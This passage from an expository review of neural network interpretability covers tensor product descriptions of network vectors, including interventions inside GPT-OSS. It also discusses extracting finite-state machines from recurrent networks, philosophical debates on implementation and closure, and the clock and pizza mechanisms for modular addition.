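McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network on three tasks, ten times each. The tasks were copying a list of letters, reversing it, and interleaving it, which means taking letters alternately from the start and the end (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). The networks were a feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer, and a modified transformer whose decoder sees only one vector. When positions were counted from both ends, replacement succeeded for over 99% of lists in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and for 97.3% when the modified transformer reversed lists.

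Alphabetical sorting served as a control, because the order of the input doesn't matter for it. The formula without positions, which had failed on the other tasks, fitted the sorting networks fairly well, so the method doesn't find order in every network. It also doesn't always find a near-perfect formula, since the best scheme for the sorting transformer reached only 87.1%.

A language model has a vector for each token at each layer, but no single vector for a whole sentence. The researchers guessed that the full stop's vector gathers information about the words before it. To test this, they trained separate reader networks for seven models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, to reconstruct the text from that vector alone. The reader networks made no mistakes on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They usually reproduced over 85% of noun lists exactly, and over half of longer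 sentences with varied grammar.

The readers then received the formula's vectors in place of the real ones. With roles for subject, verb and object, they still made no mistakes on the simple sentences. On the lists, vectors built from 12 roles based on position from both ends worked about as well as the real vectors, and much better than vectors built from 301 roles based on the preceding word.

For the longer sentences, the researchers compared positions with syntactic roles such as "adjective of the subject", and positions fitted clearly better. The readers had learned to write out words in order, which might have favoured positions, so the researchers trained new ones to write a parse of the sentence. Positions still fitted better. The full stop therefore seems to store a sentence mainly as a numbered list of words. Other research has found a good deal of syntax in language models, which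 they may hold at other tokens.

A formula can pass the replacement test without accounting for the whole vector. Zhang and McCoy's formulas captured 94% of the variation in the small recurrent networks' vectors on average, which was enough for the decoder to be right 99.97% of the time. For three language models' vectors at the full stop of simple sentences, they report only that the formulas captured over 60%. A formula may therefore capture all the information about who did what to whom while leaving up to two-fifths of the variation unexplained.

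### Replacing GPT-OSS's own vectors

The readers were new networks, so these results don't show that a language model itself uses the structure. To test whether one does, McCoy and colleagues replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and let the model answer. They gave it arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, syllogisms, short Python programs whose output it had to predict, and sentences to turn into the passive, the present tense or a question. For each problem, they replaced every vector that varied between problems, at all 25 layers.

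In the most successful formula, each token's vector holds that token and all the tokens before it. Each role combines the stored word's place in the structure of the task with the place of the token that stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" stores "spy" in the role "subject noun, as recorded at the verb". With these roles, replacement lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points, with the largest drop in arithmetic. Formulas that stored only the current token or used only positions did worse, although the position-only formulas came close on the sentence tasks.

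The formula describes how GPT-OSS stores a problem but not how it solves it. The formula adds a separate contribution for each token, so no number in the vectors it produces can equal the product of two digits for all their possible values. GPT-OSS presumably computes such products at later tokens, whose vectors the researchers didn't replace.

### Moving an adjective

The replacement test treats the formula as a whole, but researchers can also test its parts by intervention. Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. To make it respond as if the economists were polite, the researchers take GPT-OSS's own vector $\mathbf{h}$ at the full stop and change it to

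$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{f}_{\text{polite}} \otimes \mathbf{r}_{\text{object adjective}}) + \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{f}_{\text{polite}} \otimes \mathbf{r}_{\text{subject adjective}}).$$

They make corresponding changes at every other token and layer where the formula gives different vectors for the two sentences. GPT-OSS should then write "The polite economists stop the tourists", although its input hasn't changed. Moving an adjective from object to subject worked in 98.0% of cases, and moving a relative clause, which requires many more changes, worked in 95.8%.

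The researchers tried 31 types of intervention across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, and the mean accuracy was 90.3%. Some interventions changed a filler instead of a role. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 * −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and this type of intervention worked in 97.8% of cases. Filler changes usually worked almost as well when the researchers edited only the filler's token, but role changes worked much less well that way. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mainly at the word itself and its place in the structure across many tokens.

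In GPT-OSS, subtracting one calculated part and adding another usually changes the output as predicted. This is good evidence that a part can have effects even if an analyst can only recover it by calculation, which Fodor and McLaughlin had doubted.

These interventions might still have worked by changing an adjective's position in a numbered list. To find out, the researchers used pairs of sentences like these:

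| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian. | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian. |
| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian. | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian. |

In both rows, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place, but its grammatical role changes in different ways. If only position mattered, the vectors that produce the first change would also produce the second. For this type of pair in the present-tense task, the matching vectors always worked and the swapped ones never did. The difference was smaller when the sentences contained relative clauses, where swapped vectors worked in up to 61% of cases. Grammatical structure therefore matters, but position may also matter in some sentences.

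### Combinations missing from the fit

None of these tests rules out a simpler code with an arbitrary vector for each combination of letter and position. In such a code, the vector for "A in first place" would have no systematic relation to the one for "A in second place". A network could store lists this way without binding letters to roles, and the formula might still fit it.

The researchers therefore fitted the formula again while withholding certain combinations. For example, the fitting data might include C in every place except the third, and other letters in third place. The network itself had been trained on all the combinations, so this tests how the network encodes lists, not whether it can handle new ones.

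Even without a systematic code, the formula could sometimes succeed by elimination. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the training data never had A, C or D in those places. If the formula places M, Q and W correctly, the other three letters can be matched to the remaining places in 3! = 6 ways, so a random guess is right one time in six. With $n$ unseen combinations, the baseline is $1/n!$, which is 1/2 for two and 1/24 for four.

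Performance was well above this baseline for almost every network, including all seven language models at their middle layers. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the transformer that interleaved letters. As a control, the researchers built one encoder that used real tensor products and another that used a random vector for each combination. The formula matched both encoders well when fitted on all the combinations, but on unseen combinations it worked for the first encoder and failed completely for the second.

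These results required a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions. In the tests used to set the penalty's strength, which covered vectors from three language models and five unseen combinations, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The formulas in the earlier replacement tests had no such penalty. So a systematic formula exists for these vectors, but a high replacement score doesn't mean that the training program has found it.

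The analyst also has to propose the roles, and a formula with richer roles can fit a network that uses a simpler code. For example, roles that give a filler's position from both ends will fit a network that encodes only the position from the left. Several other ways of binding fillers to roles are special cases of this formula, so a good fit doesn't identify which one a network uses. The formula also doesn't explain how the network produces its vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a feather's structure without studying how feathers grow.

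### Approximate symbols or exact ones?

McCoy and colleagues reject the elimination view because their networks developed symbol structure without having it built in, and because GPT-OSS depends on that structure when it answers. The success of such networks is therefore no reason to drop symbols from theories of thought. They reject the implementation view because replacements and interventions usually, but not always, work. They defend the approximation view, which they call "limitivism". In their version, networks approach exact symbol systems in some limit, perhaps as training, size or numerical precision increases, but McCoy and colleagues don't commit to a particular limit.

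The 90.3% mean accuracy is weak evidence against the implementation view, because interventions on an exact symbol system would also sometimes fail if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles or fitted the vectors imperfectly. The evidence against the elimination view is stronger, but the tasks favored this result, since a short symbolic program could solve each one perfectly. Ordinary language is much less regular, and the researchers leave it for future work.

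At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the readers reconstructed 71% of the longer sentences from the real full-stop vectors and 96% from the formula's, even though they had trained only on real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors contain the formula's structure in a noisy form. In their view, the readers learn to rely on that structure, so they do better when the formula supplies a clean version.

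This explanation is plausible, but the formula had an advantage because it received the correct words and positions, while the real vector contains only what GPT-OSS has kept. Suppose a reader decides whether an adjective belongs to the subject by checking whether one quantity is positive. The formula always sets that quantity to +1 or −1. In the real vector, other influences shift it by up to 1.5 in either direction, so the sign is sometimes wrong. Those influences could be random noise or useful information about something else, such as which words are likely to come next.

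The result therefore supports the claim that real vectors contain the formula's structure but also depart from it. The departures aren't necessarily mistakes, because GPT-OSS learned to predict the next token, not to repeat the last sentence. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether they are mistakes, but suggest that they may help networks combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of language.

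### The same structure with less familiar content

Language models often handle unfamiliar combinations less well than familiar ones, though one might expect them to handle both equally well if they bind words to roles systematically. GPT-4, for example, counted 30 letters much more reliably than 29. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested for this difference using sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Half of the 360 sentences described plausible events, and the other half had the same grammar but described implausible ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter.

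Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash questions such as who chased whom in sentences with nested clauses. Without extended reasoning, the models' accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausibility made little difference up to two nested clauses. From three onwards, the models did better on plausible sentences, and with six the average advantage was over nine percentage points. Claude's median gap across all depths and question types was 26.8 points.

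Some of this gap may come from odd wording, because the implausible half includes sentences like "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". The models were also more accurate with extended reasoning, and newer models may do better. But a system that relied only on grammatical roles should not do worse as the events become less plausible.

Such failures don't prove that a model lacks symbol structure. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that people fail in similar ways. Someone who can state how to tell odd numbers from even ones may still mistake 798 for odd.

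McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic codes only for combinations that appeared in its training data. Their example is word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". If "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. The code for the other words would still look systematic, but the program couldn't extend it to the missing word.

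Their full-stop experiments avoided the most troublesome sentences. They never put one relative clause inside another, and their verbs made sense with any of the nouns as subject or object. Fitting the formula to deeply nested, implausible sentences could show whether a model stores the wrong roles, or stores the right ones but answers based on what usually happens. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test or any reply to the paper.

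## Recurrent networks described as finite-state machines

A tensor product formula describes what a network stores at one moment. To describe how a recurrent network's state changes from one moment to the next, researchers have often used finite-state machines, which are among the simplest models of computation.

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state. The machine accepts a string if it finishes in a state designated as accepting. A machine that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, Even and Odd, with Even as the accepting state. It starts in Even, stays where it is on a 0 and switches on a 1. Given 1011, it goes to Odd, Odd, Even and Odd, so it rejects the string. Two states are enough for strings of any length because the machine doesn't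 store the number of 1s.

### Cutting a continuous space into regions

A recurrent network's hidden state is a list of numbers that can vary continuously. The smallest network for the even–odd task has one hidden unit, with an activation $h$ between −1 and 1. Hand-picked weights are enough to show what training could produce:

$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\tanh(2h_t) & \text{if the symbol is 0}\\ \tanh(-2h_t) & \text{if the symbol is 1.}\end{cases}$$

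The network starts at $h = -0.2$, and a negative activation means "even". On the string 1011, $h$ takes the values 0.38, 0.64, −0.86 and 0.94. The value is different after each symbol, but its sign is correct each time. The machine's state Odd corresponds to all positive values of $h$.

Someone who hadn't chosen these weights wouldn't know to divide the line at zero. In 1996 Christian Omlin and Lee Giles proposed dividing the range of every hidden unit into equal intervals. Their program takes one activation from each region it reaches and records which region each symbol leads to from there. With four intervals, it would produce this table for the small network.

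| Region | Activation used | Next region on 0 | Next region on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (−1 to −0.5) | −0.64 | A | D | Even |
| B (−0.5 to 0), the start | −0.20 | B | C | Even |
| C (0 to 0.5) | 0.38 | D | A | Odd |
| D (0.5 to 1) | 0.64 | D | A | Odd |

Two states are equivalent if no further input could lead them to different outputs. C and D have identical rows, so the program can merge them. A and B are then equivalent too, because each leads to an even region on 0 and an odd region on 1. Merging them leaves the two-state machine.

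The table's entry for region B on a 0 is true for only some activations in B. The activation −0.20 moves to −0.38, which is still in B, but −0.38 moves to −0.64, which is in A. Testing only one activation per region can't reveal this. The error is harmless here because A and B merge anyway, but in another network it could produce the wrong machine.

The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Cutting each unit's range in half gives 256 regions for eight units, the number Omlin and Giles used, and 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, for 50 units. Other researchers grouped the hidden states they observed into clusters, but they had to choose the number of clusters before they knew how many states the finite-state machine needed.

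### Extracting a machine by asking questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided choosing the regions in advance by using L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns a machine from a teacher who can say whether a given string is acceptable and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is incorrect, the teacher has to supply a string on which it fails.

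Suppose the teacher accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. L\* finds that the teacher accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1, 10 and 11. A two-state machine that accepts only strings without 1s fits these answers, so L\* proposes it. The teacher returns 111, a string that it accepts but the machine rejects. L\* then appends a 1 to the strings 1 and 11. The teacher rejects the first result, 11, and accepts the second, 111, so 1 and 11 must lead to different states. Adding a third state makes the machine correct.

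A trained network can easily answer the first kind of question, because it can classify any string. The second kind, whether a proposed machine matches the network, is much harder because nobody can compare the two on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues use a second, rough description of the network, which divides its hidden space into regions and starts with just one. A program compares this description with the L\* machine until the two conflict, then runs the network on the strings involved. If the network contradicts the L\* machine, the program returns a counterexample to L\*. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the program splits one of them. Every state in the resulting machine therefore comes from particular strings that the network has classified. However, the two descriptions can agree and still both be wrong about the network.

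Weiss and colleagues' method recovered the correct machine in under two seconds for networks trained on each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages. They also trained networks on randomly generated machines with ten states and three symbols. For one common type of network, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of strings on average, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. Dividing each unit's range in half, as in Omlin and Giles's method, did not produce a complete machine for the same networks within 1,000 seconds and often created more than 60,000 states.

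Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, also obtained faithful machines for every Tomita grammar, by merging states instead of splitting regions. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, extracted machines from a network that predicts language, a less tidy task than recognising a small artificial language.

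### What accurate networks had learned

No finite-state machine can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth, because it would need a new state for each additional level. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on strings with up to 11 levels. Each machine that L\* produced was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample led to a machine that handled one more level. The machines reached a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string accepted by a network that had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

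Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can generalise in ways that finite-state machines can't. A finite-state machine that matches a network up to a depth of eight may therefore describe the network completely, or it may miss the network's ability to count beyond that depth. High agreement on the training strings can't show which is the case, but testing deeper strings might.

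Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction program found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which has an @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no such error. Weiss and colleagues report often finding simple errors in networks with perfect test scores.

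These errors are new facts about the networks, but they were found by looking for disagreements and were not implied by any finished machine. For the email network, L\* produced no useful finished machine. After almost three minutes it had proposed one with 134 states, which did barely better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine can represent what this network learned. If they are right, the network's behaviour follows from its weights but has no short description as a finite-state machine.

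### Kolen's objection

An extraction program that divides the hidden space into regions will return a finite-state machine whether or not the network works like one. In 1993 the computer scientist John Kolen argued that this machine can be an illusion, because two hidden states count as the same machine state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Hidden states that are close together may still lead to different outputs.

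One simple system doubles a number $x$ between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole part, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6. It outputs L when $x$ is below 0.5 and R otherwise. Starting from 0.20 and from 0.21, it gives the same five outputs, L, L, R, R and L. The two numbers are then 0.20 and 0.36, and the next step takes them to 0.40 and 0.72, which give different outputs. The outputs are the binary digits of the starting number, so any two different numbers eventually give different outputs, and an exact machine would need infinitely many states. Someone who extracts a machine with two states, one for each half of the range, will see it move between them like a series of coin tosses, although nothing in the system is random.

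Kolen showed in *Fool's Gold* that a recurrent network can do the same. His network has three hidden units and receives no input. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step some of them gave different outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the network's whole range of activity. Starting from a smaller region would only delay this separation.

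This objection doesn't apply to the even–odd network, because that network pulls nearby states together. Any positive activation that receives a series of 0s settles near 0.96, and positive and negative activations never mix. The objection therefore applies to only some networks, and a researcher can find out which by following nearby states over time. Kolen also acknowledged that the objection doesn't matter to an engineer who trains a network only to obtain a finite-state machine and then discards the network.

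### One spinning dot, two kinds of grammar

Kolen developed a second objection with Jordan Pollack. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) consider a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. With 12 checks per turn, the observer writes six r's and then six l's. Slower wheels give longer runs, but the two runs in a turn never differ in length by more than one.

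For a collection of wheels turning at every possible speed, the observer's records form a language in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. No finite-state machine can recognise this language, because it would run out of states for counting the r's. A machine with a stack can recognise it by adding an item to the stack for each r and removing one for each l. Linguists call languages of this kind context-free.

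The observer now divides the circle into three equal parts, r, c and l. Twelve checks per turn give four of each, and all three runs must be the same length. A single stack no longer works, because removing a plate for each c empties it and leaves nothing to compare with the l's. The language is now in the more demanding context-sensitive class, although the wheels turn exactly as before. Kolen and Pollack concluded that computational complexity can't be an intrinsic property of a physical system, the way mass is, because it depends partly on how an observer measures the system.

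They considered the reply that the dot's speed and angle together are the stack, but rejected it because a real stack lets a machine add and remove items at will, which the wheel does not allow.

The example is a weaker objection to machine extraction than it seems. One wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, so a finite-state machine can describe it. The more complex languages require a collection of wheels, or a single wheel whose speed keeps changing. The observer of a trained network also has less freedom, because its designers have already decided which inputs count as 0 and 1 and which output means "accept". The observer can still choose how to divide the hidden states, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had considered the case where that choice is unrestricted.

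### Does a rock run every program?

In a 1988 book, Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state machine. A rock, for example, is never in exactly the same physical state twice between 12:00 and 12:07, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Its condition during each of the seven minutes can be labelled $s_1$ to $s_7$. To show that the rock implements a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, Putnam defines A as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. The same method works for any other machine that has no inputs. If this method is legitimate, we learn almost nothing about a network from being told that it implements a particular machine.

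Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that an implementation must also match the transitions the machine could have made but didn't. The rock might have entered a state that isn't on Putnam's list if a passing cloud had cooled it at 12:03. Putnam had matched only one run of the machine, but the machine's transition table covers every state it could be in.

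Chalmers then weakened his own reply by showing that any system with a clock and a dial implements every machine without inputs, even by the stricter standard. The clock reliably goes through a sequence of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. The dial's unused settings supply physical states for the parts of the table that the actual run never reached. He concluded that machines without inputs are too simple to be of interest.

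Inputs make the standard much harder to meet. When the even–odd machine is in Even, it has to stay there on a 0 and move to Odd on a 1, but the rock goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ whichever symbol it is given. A device can still meet the standard if it outputs the right answers and keeps a complete record of its inputs. Each input string leaves such a device in a different state, so an analyst can assign every record with an even number of 1s to Even and the rest to Odd, and every transition will be correct, including those that never occurred. By this standard, a device that always outputs 0 implements a machine that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs 0 regardless, so long as the device also has a dial and a record of its inputs. The match comes entirely from the analyst's sorting, and the same worry arises when researchers train a mapping between a language model's internal states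 and an algorithm.

### States with parts

Chalmers's remedy was to require structured states. In what he called a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, each component has its own region of the physical system, and the system must make the correct transition from every combination of component values. Keeping a separate record of the inputs in each region doesn't meet this requirement. If the machine's first component depends on its second, changing the second region must change what the first does next, but it wouldn't affect a separate record in the first region.

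A false implementation could still succeed if every region copied the contents of all the others at every step. With three components, the records would triple in length each time. After 100 steps they would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times their original length, and the system would soon be too large to fit in the universe. The reply therefore rules out the rock and any other simple imitation of a complex machine, but not impossibly large ones. Chalmers left open which further condition would exclude those.

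Chalmers also worried that requiring separate regions might be too strict, and the networks in this field show that it is. In a tensor product network, the chaser and the chased share the same four units, so by his strict definition they are not separate components. Yet an experimenter can change the chaser from cats to mice without changing the chased animal. Chalmers suggested that a weaker form of independence might be enough, and being able to change one component without the other is a reasonable candidate.

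Some philosophers doubted that the counterfactual transitions should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of a machine running a program. Even if this is enough for arguments about consciousness, it doesn't help explain a network, because a trace doesn't include what the network would do with a different input.

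The reply also allows several descriptions of one system to be true. Chalmers accepted this, since an ordinary computer can run several programs at once. The philosopher Shagrir argued that the available theories of implementation are all consistent with a system implementing different complex machines at the same time. So a machine that correctly describes a network may not be the only one that does.

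### When a higher-level description is self-contained

A stricter way to judge a division into regions is to ask whether the merged states form a system of their own. The current merged state should determine the next one, or its probabilities, without any help from the finer detail. If $p(x \to y)$ is the probability that state $x$ leads to state $y$, then for any two groups $B$ and $C$, and any two states $x$ and $x'$ in $B$,

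$$\sum_{y \in C} p(x \to y) = \sum_{y \in C} p(x' \to y).$$

Mathematicians call this condition strong lumpability. The following process with four states satisfies it for the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To {1, 2} | To {3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
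| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

States 1 and 2 behave differently in detail, but from either one the process stays in the group {1, 2} with probability 0.7. From either state 3 or state 4, it stays in {3, 4} with probability 0.6. These two groups can therefore replace the four states when predicting the next group. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 doesn't work, because the chance of staying in {1, 3} is 0.7 from state 1 but only 0.3 from state 3. A prediction would then depend on which of the two states the process was in.

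Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, built a theory of emergence on conditions of this kind. They call a higher level informationally closed if its own history predicts its future as well as the complete lower-level history does. They proved that this is equivalent to causal closure, in which every lower-level distinction that affects the higher level's future is also visible at the higher level. They compare this to software, where the result of the command c = a + b depends on a and b, whatever the individual electrons are doing.

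One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of the $n$ molecules is chosen at random and moves to the other chamber with probability $q$. If $z$ molecules are on the left, the left chamber loses one with probability $qz/n$ and gains one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. With 40 molecules, ten of them on the left, and $q = 0.5$, these probabilities are 0.125 and 0.375. They don't depend on which ten molecules are on the left, so the number of molecules on the left is a self-contained level.

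Rosas and colleagues also define a weaker condition, computational closure. For each level, they construct the simplest machine that predicts the level's future from its past. A level is computationally closed if merging states of the lower level's machine produces its own machine. For levels that depend only on the system's current state, causal closure implies computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold. The guarantees about interventions also require access to the complete lower level, which is rarely possible with a brain but is possible with an artificial network, because all its activations are available.

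These conditions determine when a higher level can stand alone, but not whether it is surprising. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), it is unclear how the three kinds of closure relate to definitions of emergence that require novelty. This isn't a problem for weak emergence, because the two-state process follows from the four-state one by simple addition.

### What closure rules out

The even–odd network passes this test when an analyst divides its activations at zero. From any negative activation, an input of 0 leads to another negative activation and an input of 1 leads to a positive one. The doubling system fails because knowing only that $x$ is in the lower half leaves both halves equally likely at the next step, while knowing $x$ exactly determines which half comes next. Requiring closure therefore rules out the illusory machine that Kolen warned about.

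This test can't replace Chalmers's requirement, however. If only the rock's seven actual states count, Putnam's grouping passes because A always leads to B, so the test has to cover states and inputs that didn't occur. Even then, the device that records all its inputs passes, because adding a 1 to any record in Even gives a record in Odd. It also passes if the analyst sorts the records into three groups by the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by three.

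A closed description can be true but irrelevant. In the even–odd network, the distance of the activation from zero, $m$, changes according to $m_{t+1} = \tanh(2m_t)$ whichever symbol arrives. This level is closed, but it indicates only roughly how long the network has been reading. Rosas and colleagues found that a system can have many closed levels. They arrange these in a hierarchy and class some as computationally trivial. A part of a system that is pure noise, for example, is also closed.

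An analyst can exclude the clock by requiring that the groups also determine the network's output. Exactly one closed grouping that meets this requirement has the fewest states, and it is the machine that L\* is designed to find. However, every network with the same behaviour has the same smallest machine. Suppose one network tracks whether the number of 1s is even, and another tracks that number's remainder after division by four but reports only whether it is even. L\* would return a machine with the states Even and Odd for both. Nobody could tell the networks apart by their outputs, because remainders of 1 and 3 never lead to different outputs, however the string continues. The second network's extra distinctions would be visible only in its activations.

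## Modular addition: several accounts of one kind of network

Researchers have compared the inner workings of equally accurate networks most closely in small networks that learn modular addition. Adding $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$ means taking the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. On a clock, $p$ is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each number is a separate token, so the input doesn't indicate that 6 comes after 5. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. It soon gave the right answer for all of these but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training set, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.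 A network that had only memorised its training pairs couldn't have reached that accuracy on the others, so Nanda and colleagues looked in the weights for a general method.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network places the numbers around a circle. With $p = 7$, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2.

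The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add the angles. Two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the sum, with $w = 2\pi/p$:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

For 5 and 4, the first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°. The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

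On a single circle, the numbers next to the correct answer also score well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a sum of 13, where 12 and 14 score almost as high. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles. At frequency $k$, the step between consecutive numbers is $k$ times as large, so numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another. The scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 are as follows:

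| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum of 1 and 2 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The correct answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency, 1.60 with two and 3.50 with three. For $p = 113$ there are 56 different frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

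### Removing the frequencies, and removing everything else

The cosines that this method predicts explain 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the method by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, from a value that was already tiny. Removing the ten directions in the middle layer that carry the five cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

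The description covers less of the middle layer. A formula with a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the layer's 512 neurons. Replacing those 433 with their formulas increased the loss by only 3%, but the other 79 were left unchanged, so this test can't measure what they contribute.

Nanda and colleagues also used the description to learn something new about training that the accuracy curve could not have shown. They tested earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies, and with those frequencies removed. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the network gradually built up the angle method while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

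However, the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they couldn't predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as usual for such measures. The same review reports a later theory by Varma and colleagues in which memorising and general solutions compete under weight decay. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when trained further on fewer examples.

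The identities multiply cosines, but the neurons in the middle layer only add up their inputs and apply ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the network contained the products but did not explain how the neurons computed them.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with $p = 59$ and compared two designs, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always combined the two numbers in the same proportions. They concluded that the first used the method above, which they named the clock, and that the second used a different method, which they named the pizza.

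A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For $p=7$, the midpoint between 5 and 4 on the circle lies in the direction of 231.4°. Doubling this gives 462.9°, which is equivalent to 102.9°, the angle of 2. The midpoint between 0 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4°, which also doubles to 102.9°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices. A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

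The pizza's weakness is that two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Its scores have an extra factor:

$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The next table gives the score of the correct answer at frequency 1 for four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7.

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
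| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

At frequency 2, the pizza's score for 6 + 3 is 0.90, so using several circles helps here too.

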